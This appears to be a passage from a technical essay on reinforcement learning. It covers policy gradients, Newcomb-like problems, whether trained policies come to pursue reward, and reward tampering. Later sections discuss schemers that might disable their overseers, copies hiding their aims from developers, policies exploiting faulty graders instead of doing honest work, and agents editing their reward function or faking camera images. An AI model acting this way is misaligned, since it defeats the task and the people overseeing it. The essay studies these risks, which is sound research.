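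In the two-agent diagram, a critic that fully optimised W can mislead the actor, an implication Kenton and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose tidying earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, and idling always earns 0.5. An accurate critic predicts 1 for tidying and 0.5 for idling, so the actor tidies and the critic's average squared error is 1. If the critic instead predicted 0 for tidying, the actor would idle and the error would be zero, but the average reward would halve. The usual critic update doesn't push the predictions towards this outcome, because it treats the actor's choice as given and moves only the prediction towards the observed reward. Drawing W as a utility is therefore reasonable for showing what the critic responds to, but misleading if it implies that the critic fully uses its influence over the actor.

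How a system obtains its predictions can matter as much as who acts on them. Everitt and other co-authors had proposed training a recommender system on clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of on real clicks. In their diagram, the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that designers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If recommendations change people's opinions, the change affects the click data, then the predictions, then later recommendations. The diagram looks the same whether or not the designers use past clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can read incentives off a diagram only when nothing else in the system affects the mechanisms of the non-decision variables.

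### Rewards that depend on the policy

In the derivation of the policy gradient, the reward for a given action stayed the same whatever θ was. Suppose instead that the average reward for action a is r(a, θ), because someone in the environment knows the policy and reacts to it. Then

J(θ) = Σ π(a) × r(a, θ)

and the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ r(a, θ) × ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) × ∇r(a, θ)

Written as averages over the policy's actions, this is

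∇J = E[r ∇log π] + E[∇r]

REINFORCE estimates the first term and omits the second. Its update is called a score-function update because statisticians call ∇log π the score function. The second term describes how the rewards would change if θ changed, so it cannot be estimated from a single episode, which takes place under one value of θ. Evolution strategies include this term automatically because they compare the returns of different policies.

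In the example of the householder who leaves more mess for a more reliable robot, tidying earns 1 − 0.8p. The first term is therefore (1 − 0.8p) times the slope of p, and the second is −0.8p times the same slope. Training overshot the best p because it dropped the second term.

Dropping the second term is sometimes necessary, as in GRPO. GRPO's advantages depend on the policy and always average zero, so the two terms would cancel exactly and it would learn nothing if it kept both. It drops the second term by treating each advantage as a fixed number when it computes the update.

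The reward can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent at every step to find out what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if the agent's real action matches the simulated one, and −1 otherwise. The agent earns the most by ignoring its rewards, although it may have to use them to learn this.

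### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The principle of dominance recommends two-boxing because it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a conflict between this principle and the principle of maximising expected utility.

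Decision theorists disagree about which expected utility to maximise. Evidential decision theory picks the action with the largest

E[R | a]

which treats the action as evidence about everything connected with it. Causal decision theory picks the action with the largest

E[R | do(a)]

where do(a) stands for an intervention on the action, so that only its effects count. Count money in thousands of dollars, and suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.9 × 1000 = 900 and that of two-boxing is 0.1 × 1000 + 1 = 101, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. For the causal theory, let q be the probability that the opaque box is already full. One-boxing is then worth 1000q and two-boxing 1000q + 1, so two-boxing wins for every q. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes that this verdict requires only that the action be causally independent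 of the prediction.

The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, shows what a score-function update does with the problem. Let the policy one-box with probability p, and let the predictor make its own independent draw, predicting one-boxing with the same probability p. The average rewards are

one-boxing: 1000p

two-boxing: 1000p + 1

and the expected return is

J = p × 1000p + (1 − p) × (1000p + 1) = 999p + 1

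The slope of J with respect to p is +999, so the best policy always one-boxes. The score-function update uses only the difference between the two actions' average rewards, 1000p − (1000p + 1) = −1, so it lowers p. It omits the +1000 term, which is the rate at which increasing p raises the reward for either action.

If the predictor instead sees the sampled action before it fills the box, one-boxing always earns 1000 and two-boxing always earns 1. The expected return J is still 1000p + (1 − p) = 999p + 1, but the update now has the sign of 1000 − 1 = +999. A decision-maker that chose p to maximise J would pick the same p in both versions, whereas the score-function update moves p in opposite directions.

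The table adds two intermediate cases, in which the predictor sees the action only some of the time and otherwise draws independently. J is 999p + 1 in every row. Multiplying each figure by p(1 − p) gives the change in θ for a one-parameter policy like the robot's.

| How often the predictor sees the action | Full slope of J | Update's direction | Dropped term |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | +999 | −1 | +1000 |
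| once in 1,000 games | +999 | 0 | +999 |
| half the time | +999 | +499 | +500 |
| always | +999 | +999 | 0 |

These are average directions, and a real run in the first row would be extremely noisy. At p = 0.5 the average update is −0.25 times the step size, while a typical update is about 350 times the step size. With a step size small enough to leave p nearly unchanged, the drift towards two-boxing would take about two million games to exceed the noise. With a large step size and no baseline, the policy could easily get stuck on one-boxing, as the robot did on idling.

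### Causal consequence or correlate

Whether training maximises reward as a causal consequence depends on what the algorithm varies. An evolution strategy varies θ, which changes both the policy's actions and the independent predictor's forecasts, so the filled box is a causal consequence of θ. When θ is treated as the decision, even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing, because the choice of θ comes before the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* reaches a similar conclusion by considering an intervention on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on its physical action.

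A score-function update compares the average reward that accompanied each sampled action, E[R | a], with θ held at its current value. If the policy's random draw is independent of everything else, sampling actions works like a randomised trial, and E[R | a] equals E[R | do(a)]. The update then follows causal decision theory and treats the prediction as given, even though θ determined how likely it was.

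If the draw isn't independent, the update can favour an action because of a reward that the action didn't cause. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Suppose the predictor reads the seed, works out the action in advance and fills the box accordingly. The seed then determines both the action and the contents of the box, so the action doesn't cause the money to be there. But one-boxing always coincides with 1000 and two-boxing with 1, so the update's direction is +999, just as it was when the predictor saw the action. The update now matches evidential decision theory, because it can't distinguish a reward that the action caused from one that only accompanied it.

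In the graphs of *Discovering Agents*, an arrow runs to the independent predictor from the policy's mechanism node, but not from the action. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses arrows like this to show how an action can be evidence of what kind of agent took it, and so of how others see that agent.

### Policies that approve of their own actions

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for Q-learning, Sarsa and other methods that assign values to actions. Their model lets both the rewards and the next state depend directly on the policy, which they think is common when AI systems deal with people. For example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on a randomly chosen day may have fewer accidents and lose little time. But once other drivers know that this type of car always drives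 carefully, they may cut in front of it more often, which removes some of the benefit.

Bell and colleagues' theorem uses ratifiability, an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it selects has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. They show that if an agent ends up taking the actions it values most, and its value estimates become accurate, then any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable.

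In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing is the best policy, earning 10 compared with 5 for always two-boxing. But only always two-boxing is ratifiable, because two-boxing earns 5 more whatever the value of p, so a learner that meets their conditions can't converge to the best policy. An agent that stops exploring can be an exception, because if it one-boxes every time and never tries two-boxing again, it may never find out that its estimate for two-boxing is too low.

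Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but the two-term gradient suggests a similar conclusion. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each action, the average score-function update is zero only when all the actions the policy takes earn the same average reward, a condition Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. A policy can meet this condition even if a different policy would earn more.

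A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes to the city the traveller is more likely to visit. In Bell and colleagues' version, escaping earns 10, dying earns 0, and Death draws a city with the same probabilities as the traveller. If the traveller goes to Damascus with probability p, going there earns 10(1 − p) on average and going to Aleppo earns 10p. The even mixture is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The expected return is 20p(1 − p), with a slope of 20 − 40p, and a score-function update has the direction 10 − 20p. The dropped term equals the one that remains, so the update always has the right direction but half the size of the slope.

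Q-learning can still fail at this problem. A common version takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small and shrinking share of random choices, so it can never settle on an even mixture. Bell and colleagues conclude that it can't converge to any policy. A "softmax" learner, which gives better actions higher probability without always picking the best, did better on an asymmetric variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. It reliably found this policy if the researchers reduced its randomness slowly enough. But even softmax learners seem to cycle endlessly in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. Bell and colleagues support this with simulations but could not prove it.

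An earlier experiment seems to contradict Bell and colleagues' result on Newcomb's problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tested Sarsa and other simple learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners took the actions that maximise expected utility, which the researchers attribute to reinforcement learning maximising expected reward. The two findings are compatible if the predictors worked differently. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Q-learning can then converge to one-boxing.

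Bell and colleagues also mention a possible remedy, learning a function that predicts the expected return of a whole policy instead of the value of each action. This could in principle supply the missing term, but they leave open whether it is practical. Earlier work by other researchers showed that learners that assign values directly to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

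### When the overseer has a decision theory too

The reward may come from someone's judgement of an action. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that maximises the score it receives from an overseer, who estimates how much utility the designer gets from the agent's action. The agent can predict its score using either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)], and the overseer has a similar choice when estimating the designer's utility. Oesterheld asks whose decision theory determines what the agent does.

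Whether the overseer's decision theory affects the agent's choice depends on what the overseer can see. If the overseer sees how much money the agent won in Newcomb's problem and uses that amount as the reward, the overseer's theory makes no difference, because knowing the agent's action would not change the reward. The choice then depends on the agent's own theory, so the agent one-boxes if it follows evidential decision theory and two-boxes if it follows causal decision theory.

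Suppose instead that the money goes into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an overseer who uses evidential decision theory scores one-boxing at 900 and two-boxing at 101. An overseer who uses causal decision theory, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, scores them at 500 and 501. The agent's action now directly causes its score, so both kinds of agent choose whatever the overseer scores higher. Oesterheld proves that, in general, the overseer's decision theory determines the choice when the overseer judges only the action, and the agent's theory determines it when the overseer's observations of the world make the action uninformative. He treats these cases as the two ends of a range.

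Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory describes current learning algorithms. In his second case, if the overseer always gives the same score for the same action, the reward doesn't depend on θ and the dropped term in a score-function update is zero. The update then follows the full slope of the expected score, which is +799 under the evidential overseer and −1 under the causal one. Training therefore maximises the score as a causal consequence of the action, even though the evidential overseer's score includes the million dollars because they correlate with the action. Oesterheld notes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail must have the overseer assign rewards before it learns the outcome. This makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

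## Whether the trained policy comes to pursue reward

Training raises expected reward, at least roughly, but concluding that the trained policy wants reward requires a further premise about how policies come to have aims. Researchers have disagreed about that premise since at least 2019, and one of the main participants has partly changed his mind.

### Optimised and optimising

In 2019 the AI researcher Vladimir Mikulik distinguished being optimised for something from optimising for it. A bottle cap can be highly optimised for sealing bottles, but it doesn't optimise for anything. Humans have aims, but they seldom aim for the replication that evolution optimised them for. Mikulik points out that donating sperm and eggs would otherwise be far more popular. Similarly, a trained policy could have no aims, have aims other than reward, or aim for reward.

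His main example is a program that learns to get through mazes. It earns a reward for reaching the exit door, which is red in every training maze. Its designers then freeze the policy and put it in mazes where the doors are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. The program may head for the blue doors, head for the red objects, or get lost. We can't predict which from its training record, because a program seeking doors and a program seeking red things would both have gone to the red door. A program seeking reward would have done the same in training, and in the new mazes it would go wherever it expected to earn reward. The example therefore shows that a perfect training record is consistent with several aims, but it doesn't rule out reward as the program's actual aim.

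Mikulik's second argument was that the reward function can't be the policy's objective. Standard algorithms use the reward between actions to change the parameters and don't pass it to the policy, and he held that nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That seems too strong. People save for grandchildren they may never meet, and they need only the idea of a grandchild to do so. A policy that had picked up the idea of reward from somewhere else could pursue it in the same way.

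Access to the reward signal might still affect how likely a policy is to pursue reward. A commenter on Mikulik's essay imagined a light in the corner of everyone's eye that came on whenever they did something that would leave them more descendants. People who evolved with such a light might have come to care about it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, objected to Mikulik's slogan that utility is not reward. For Dai, the two words already distinguished agents that maximise a utility function from agents that maximise a reward signal. Mikulik suspected that his distinction and Dai's were both between internal goals and external signals. Another participant replied that the two distinctions vary independently, and gave an example of each combination.

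| | Maximises a utility | Maximises a reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at what its training selected for | paperclip maximiser | "dumb" agent trained by reinforcement learning |
| Aims at something else | human in reflective equilibrium | rat |

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, which is also what its makers selected for. The rat pursues a reward signal in its own brain, although evolution selected it for having offspring. The human has thought about their values until the values stopped changing, and they too value something other than the replication that evolution selected for.

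"The policy maximises reward" can mean that the policy's behaviour earns the most reward or that the policy aims at reward. A robot that cares only about clean floors, and is rewarded only for clean floors, maximises reward in the first sense. But unlike a reward-seeking policy, it wouldn't press a button that records a reward of 1 and leaves the floor dirty.

### What an update strengthens

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner went further than Mikulik. He argued that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these need not involve any thought of reward. Suppose the robot puts rubbish in the bin because one part of its network detects rubbish and another part then moves the arm. The update strengthens that connection. If the robot later learns that a button produces the rewards, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press more often in future, but nothing in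 its training has made that a reason to press. If it already aims to keep rooms tidy, it has a reason not to press the button, since pressing could replace that aim with another.

Turner allows for an exception in which repeated updates could produce a reward-seeking policy. If the robot acts on the thought that an action will earn reward, and the reward arrives, the update strengthens that thought too. His argument therefore depends on which computations the robot is already running when it starts to receive rewards.

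He also disputes the argument that selection for reward must produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot trains in a blue room, blue walls accompany every reward, yet hardly anyone expects it to seek blue walls. He thinks evolution also shows that "selected for X" doesn't generally imply "pursues X".

Evidence from humans doesn't clearly support either side. Turner thinks that most people, if they had to choose between a pizza and the pleasure of eating it, would take the pleasure. He counts such cases as the best remaining evidence that learners can come to value reward itself. Paul Christiano replied that human brains do so much besides searching for high reward that they are weak evidence about a policy trained by gradient descent.

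Turner has since narrowed the essay's claim twice. In 2023 he limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy without building a model of how the world responds. In 2025 he added that, when he wrote the essay, he hadn't understood how much pretraining changes the starting point for reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about rewards, graders and tests. The model may therefore have thoughts about reward from the first update, and Turner now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

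This second concession weakens the comparison with the blue wall. The comparison worked because an untrained robot has no more reason to think about reward than about the wall, but a pretrained model solving a programming exercise has a good reason to think about how someone will grade its solution. Turner's point about the logic still holds, but what a given model will pursue becomes, as he says, an empirical question.

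### A reward that training misses

Even a very large reward can fail to shape a policy. Suppose the robot can also open a panel and press a service button that enters a reward of 100 in the log. At first it tidies about half the time, idles about half the time, and presses the button once in a million attempts. A utility maximiser that knew the rewards would press the button every time.

With three actions the robot needs more than one parameter. In a softmax policy, each action a has a score θ_a, called its logit, and

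π(a) = e^(θ_a) / Σ e^(θ_b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Raising one logit makes that action more probable and the others less so. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, derives the slope of the expected return J with respect to each logit:

slope for θ_a = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

An action's logit therefore moves in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. In the example, J is 0.5 × 1 + 0.000001 × 100, or about 0.5001.

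| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Slope for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.25 |
| idle | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5001 | −0.25 |
| press the button | 100 | 0.000001 | 99.5 | 0.0001 |

The button's advantage is about 200 times that of tidying, but its probability is 500,000 times smaller, so tidying's logit rises about 2,500 times faster.

Geodesic notes that in this model the exact gradient always reaches the action with the highest reward, so the robot does eventually learn to press the button. In a calculation made for this example, with a step size of 1, the robot tidies 99% of the time after about 50 updates. By then, the growth in tidying's logit has reduced the button's probability to one in five million. That probability keeps falling for about a million updates, to roughly one in 370 million, before the button's larger reward starts to raise it. The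 button becomes the dominant action after about four million updates.

A real training run samples its actions, so no update includes the reward of 100 until the robot presses the button. On the path just described, the robot has about a 0.3% chance of pressing it at least once in the first million attempts. If it does, the resulting update adds nearly 100 to the button's logit, and the robot will press it almost every time from then on. Two runs with the same rewards and the same starting point can therefore end with different policies because of one sampled action.

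### What the convergence theorems assume

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends with an optimal policy, which might seem to prove that the robot must find the button. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. A huge reward in one state eventually changes the best action in every other state. He says such an algorithm could make someone cross the world for cocaine they had never tried.

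The robot's training doesn't meet the conditions of such theorems. Value iteration requires knowing the rewards and the consequences of every action in advance. Q-learning doesn't, but its guarantee holds only if the learner tries every action infinitely often. The robot's policy determines how often it presses the button, and training makes those presses rarer. The policy improvement theorem assumes that each step switches to the action with the highest value under the current policy. A policy-gradient step only shifts some probability, and little of it goes to actions that are already rare.

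Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, adds that a capable learner shouldn't explore everything, because that would include dropping an anvil on its own head. A designer would want a robot that can foresee the result and avoid it. The same foresight would let the robot avoid experiments that might change its aims, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs.

The theorems also don't prove that a trained policy aims at reward. Even if the robot's policy did converge and the robot pressed the button every time, the policy could still be a table that lists the best action for each state in training and has no entry for any other situation.

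A failure of exploration doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely for a large model either. A neural network shares its parameters between situations, so a model that has read about service buttons may try one early. Developers also watch for rewards that their systems fail to collect. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily produce actions that maximise reward. It adds that the researchers are agents who want to build a system that maximises reward. If they knew about the 100 points and wanted the robot to earn them, they could show it where the button was.

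### How reward-seeking could win out

Christiano's main objection is that, over a long training run, gradient descent should favour a policy that aims at reward. Once a policy understands its situation well, he argues, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to beat trying to complete the task. The two differ whenever the scoring is faulty, for example when a grader accepts a program that doesn't work. He also doubts that incomplete exploration could prevent this, since a policy would learn to aim at the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

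Geodesic's model can represent both positions. It applies the softmax formula to patterns of thought instead of actions, and gives each pattern the average reward of the actions it leads to. Suppose two patterns, one aimed at clean floors and the other at reward, always tidy in training. They have the same advantage A, so the gap between their logits changes at the rate

(π_floor − π_reward) × A

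and whichever pattern starts ahead increases its lead. For instance, let the robot start with a useless pattern 90% of the time, the floor pattern 7% and the reward pattern 3%. If training follows the exact gradient until the useless pattern is down to 1%, the floor pattern ends at about 96% and the reward pattern below 3%. Exchanging the 7 and the 3 exchanges the results, while the average reward at every point in training stays exactly the same. No amount of staring at the reward curve would reveal which robot the householder had.

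Geodesic also considers unequal rewards. Honest work on a set of tasks earns 0.8 on average because some of the tasks are too hard, while exploiting the scoring always earns 1. From an equal start, the policy learns to exploit the scoring. If exploitation is rare enough at the start, the policy learns honest work first, as Turner would predict. But as the average reward J approaches 0.8, honest work has almost no advantage left, while exploitation still has an advantage of 0.2, so a long enough run ends in exploitation, as Christiano expects.

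In this model, the disagreement is about how long training lasts and whether sampling ever finds the alternative. But the model gives each pattern its own logit, while motives in a real network presumably share much of their machinery. Geodesic itself warns that toy models can't prove that language models will behave this way.

Byrnes takes a position between the two. He says that if reward and task completion go together in the first few examples, the learner may come to aim for task completion, reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. A learner that came to aim for task completion, and was by then capable enough to influence its own training, might act to keep that aim. He claims only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He is also reluctant to generalise about reinforcement learning agents, because the term covers algorithms that have little in common.

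Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk objected instead that Turner's point wasn't new. In 2019 they co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Mikulik and others. Hubinger says the paper is explicit that nobody knows how to make a system optimise a specified reward function. Van Merwijk adds that its account of deceptive systems already treats reward as something that reinforces existing computations. To him, whether to call reward an "objective" is a choice of words. Turner replied that people kept telling him the point was obvious and then reasoning as though it were false. Despite this dispute, none of them thinks that the training objective determines what the policy pursues.

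### Motives in a causal graph

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model, which puts the selection argument into a causal graph. The graph starts with a cognitive pattern, something inside the policy that drives its actions, and follows the effects of those actions. For the robot, sweeping leads to a clean floor, which leads to a reward. The reward causes an update that strengthens the pattern, so the pattern has influence over the robot once the robot is in people's homes, and that influence has further effects.

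A pattern can aim at any link in this chain. As Mallen explains in the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model asks which patterns act during training in ways that most cause their own selection. He describes three prominent families:

- Fitness-seekers aim at having influence after training, or at something that comes just before it in the chain, such as reward.
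- Schemers aim at something that influence would let them achieve later, and pursue selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims from earlier in the chain. A robot might sweep visible dirt and flatter the householder, and between them these habits might score as well as anything else.

The best members of all three families behave alike in training, so the graph can't be used to choose between them. After training, they can behave differently. A schemer might try to disable the people who oversee it, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a plan that resembles nothing in training.

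Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that other considerations have to settle which motivation is most likely. A single aim that applies everywhere is simple, and many different situations would reinforce it, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its real goal. If that extra step goes unused in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

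Reward has no special place among the things fitness-seekers pursue, either. A policy gradient weights each action by its return, and with discounting, the action with the highest return may not be the one that leads to the highest total reward over the episode. With a discount factor below one half, training selects for sweeping by hand over fetching the vacuum cleaner. A robot that wanted the highest total would fetch the vacuum cleaner, for a total of 3 instead of 2, and training would select against it. Training favours policies that pursue the quantity closest to selection in the graph, so Redwood Research lists policies that pursue the return on each action, or deployment itself, alongside those that pursue reward.

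A commenter on *Fitness-Seekers* doubted that a general aim helps as much as this suggests, because wanting to do well in evaluations is a small part of a policy. The robot still has to learn how to sweep, and if that is just as hard to learn with the aim as without it, the aim has no clear advantage over a kludge. In his follow-up, Mallen acknowledges a larger gap in the model, which leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. He thinks this reflection might be the main cause of those motives.

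### More tasks, longer horizons

*Physics of RL*, another post from 2026, tries to calculate when a general aim would pay. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. If z is the share of the first kind, x their average reward and y the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

z × x + (1 − z) × y

Reward-seeking grows stronger while x is larger than y. But the model also improves at the task by ordinary means, which raises y and can close the gap before z has grown. On a single task, reward-seeking prevails if it starts with a large enough advantage or if its skill improves quickly enough.

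Training on more tasks can favour habits that are useful across many of them. Skill at sweeping is of little use in algebra, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward could help with both. The post assumes that what a model learns on one task can carry over to others and that these effects add up. If z is 0.001 and x exceeds y by 0.2, the same kind of one-parameter curve as the tidying robot's gives a gradient for z of about 0.0002 on one task. If 100 other tasks each have the same gradient and a tenth of it carries over, the total is 11 times as large, while a habit that doesn't carry over gets no such increase.

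In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. The relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Turner had raised a similar possibility in his essay, that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more than any task-specific skill.

Much of this result comes from the simulations' assumptions that reward-seeking starts with a higher average reward and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. A commenter objected that abilities other than reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, also carry over. The post also counts a model as reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about getting reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. Some such models would still choose the task without the reward. The post recommends testing its hypothesis about variety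 on small language models whose starting skills researchers can set.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes two kinds of policy that would pursue reward for its own sake, if training produced one. One kind would seek reward only in the current episode, and the other would seek it for every copy that shares its parameters. The second is more dangerous, because copies could cooperate and would have a reason to hide their aims from developers. Text about AI tends to describe a model as a single individual with one name, which might encourage the broader aim before reinforcement learning starts.

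Training might then erode the broader aim. If episodes can affect each other, a policy that gives up reward now to help a later copy scores lower than one that doesn't. But a policy with the broader aim might also learn not to act on it until training was over. For models in the near future, the post tentatively gives 55% to a policy with the narrow aim, 25% to one with the broad aim that protects it in this way, and 20% to one with the broad aim that doesn't. These figures assume that the policy already pursues reward, and they are judgements about the arguments, with little experimental evidence.

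### Policies that adapt after training

The discussion so far has treated the trained policy as a fixed set of habits or aims, but the essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that even a model-free update can produce a policy that keeps learning. His example has two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE and then frozen behaves like the frozen robot, and keeps pulling the left lever after the reward has moved to the right one.

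A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can do better. Its designers give it the history of rewards as an input and train it with the same algorithm while the payout occasionally switches levers. After training, with its parameters frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times following a switch and then changes to the other one.

Under some conditions, five failures is about what careful inference would require to conclude that the levers have switched. Suppose the good lever pays 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and the odds that the levers have just switched start at 1 to 50. Each failure on the lever that had been good multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The odds are about 30 to 50 after four failures and 69 to 50 after five, so a switch becomes more likely than not at the fifth. REINFORCE does not do this calculation, but it adjusted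 the network until the network behaved as if it were doing so.

Gwern concludes that an algorithm with no model of its environment can create a policy that has one and uses it to get reward. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a policy must be simple because the update that trains it is simple. It doesn't settle whether such a policy seeks reward, though, because the levers offer no task apart from the reward. Gwern also notes that a one-line rule that switches levers after about five failures could replace the recurrent network with a tiny fraction of the computation, and nobody would say that rule wants anything.

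The recurrent network is an exception to Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that learned policies are generally not agents, because it passes their test without retraining, at least for this kind of change. If the payouts became random regardless of its actions, there would be no reason for it to respond to them, which is how their test identifies a utility.

However, the utility that the test would find is the reward in the network's input. During training, the algorithm used this same number to change the parameters, but the number in the input can now differ from the one in the official log. If someone showed the network a 1 for every pull of the left lever while the log recorded a 0, the network would keep pulling the left lever.

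Large language models adapt in this way within a single conversation. A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and try something else, with its parameters frozen. If it changes its approach whenever the current one stops working, it passes the test for whatever "working" means. The aim might be a program that does what the user asked, a program that passes the tests, or an answer that a grader would have liked. Researchers can separate these aims by changing one and leaving the others alone. For example, they can tell the model that the tests are faulty and see which program it submits.

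The result holds only for the changes tested. A network trained on two levers may not adapt to a third, and a model that abandons a faulty test in one conversation may exploit it in another. The policy also can't adapt to a change until it observes some sign of it. A language model in ordinary use usually receives no reward, so if it pursues reward there, it has to infer that reward from the prompt, the tests and the user's replies.

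## Interfering with the reward: what the model predicts

Suppose an agent's utility is its observed reward, and it plans well. It might be a language model that came to pursue reward in training, or a program written from the start to plan for reward. Anything that raises the reward is then worth doing to the agent, including changing the process that produces it. Such a change is called reward tampering, or often wireheading in writing on AI.

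Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which agents have a reason to tamper. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. If a robot's scoring rule rewards clean floors, a clean floor meets both conditions, and so does a rewritten scoring rule if the robot can reach the file that contains it.

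Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written rule. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for every load of dirt it sweeps up, it can exploit the rule by emptying its dustbin onto the floor and sweeping up the same dirt again, whereas editing the rule would be tampering.

### The reward function as a node

Everitt and colleagues give the reward function its own circle in the causal influence diagram, and let the agent's actions affect it. Call the robot's first action A₁, the room afterwards S₂, the reward function in force by then Θ₂, and the resulting reward R₂. Arrows run to R₂ from both S₂ and Θ₂, since the reward depends on the room and on the rule that scores it. If the robot can edit the file, an arrow also runs from A₁ to Θ₂. The action now has two paths to the reward:

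A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The householder benefits only from the path through the room, but an agent that maximises observed reward has no reason to prefer it. The path through Θ₂ shows only that tampering *may* be an instrumental goal, because the agent would gain nothing by editing a rule that already gave every room the maximum reward. Without such a path, tampering could not be an instrumental goal.

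The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. It is corrected when the agent walks past the user. Two other tiles flip the value of a rock or of a diamond between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An optimal reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

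Nothing in the grid's physics makes those two tiles special, and to an optimiser, stepping on either is a move like any other. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering in an ordinary Markov decision process without first stating which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions the user expects it to be right.

An agent can also leave the rule alone and change what the rule receives as input. Let O₂ be the camera image that the rule scores, and let Θᴼ₂ describe how the image depends on the room. The path is then

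A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a lens. An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to hold back, because it needs accurate images to find its way. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can add fake diamonds to that camera's images without affecting its own view.

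### Judging plans by the current rule

Jürgen Schmidhuber met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His remedy was to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At time k, the agent predicts the future states S_t and maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

The sum no longer includes the future reward function Θ_t, so the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ disappears. The agent gains nothing from switching to a rule that would give it 10 for idling, because today's rule gives idling 0.

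A longer path can survive, though. The future rule determines what the agent does later, and its later actions still affect rooms that today's rule scores:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

This path counts only if the agent, when it plans, allows for the change in its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does so TI-considering and one that doesn't TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to pursue different things at different times.

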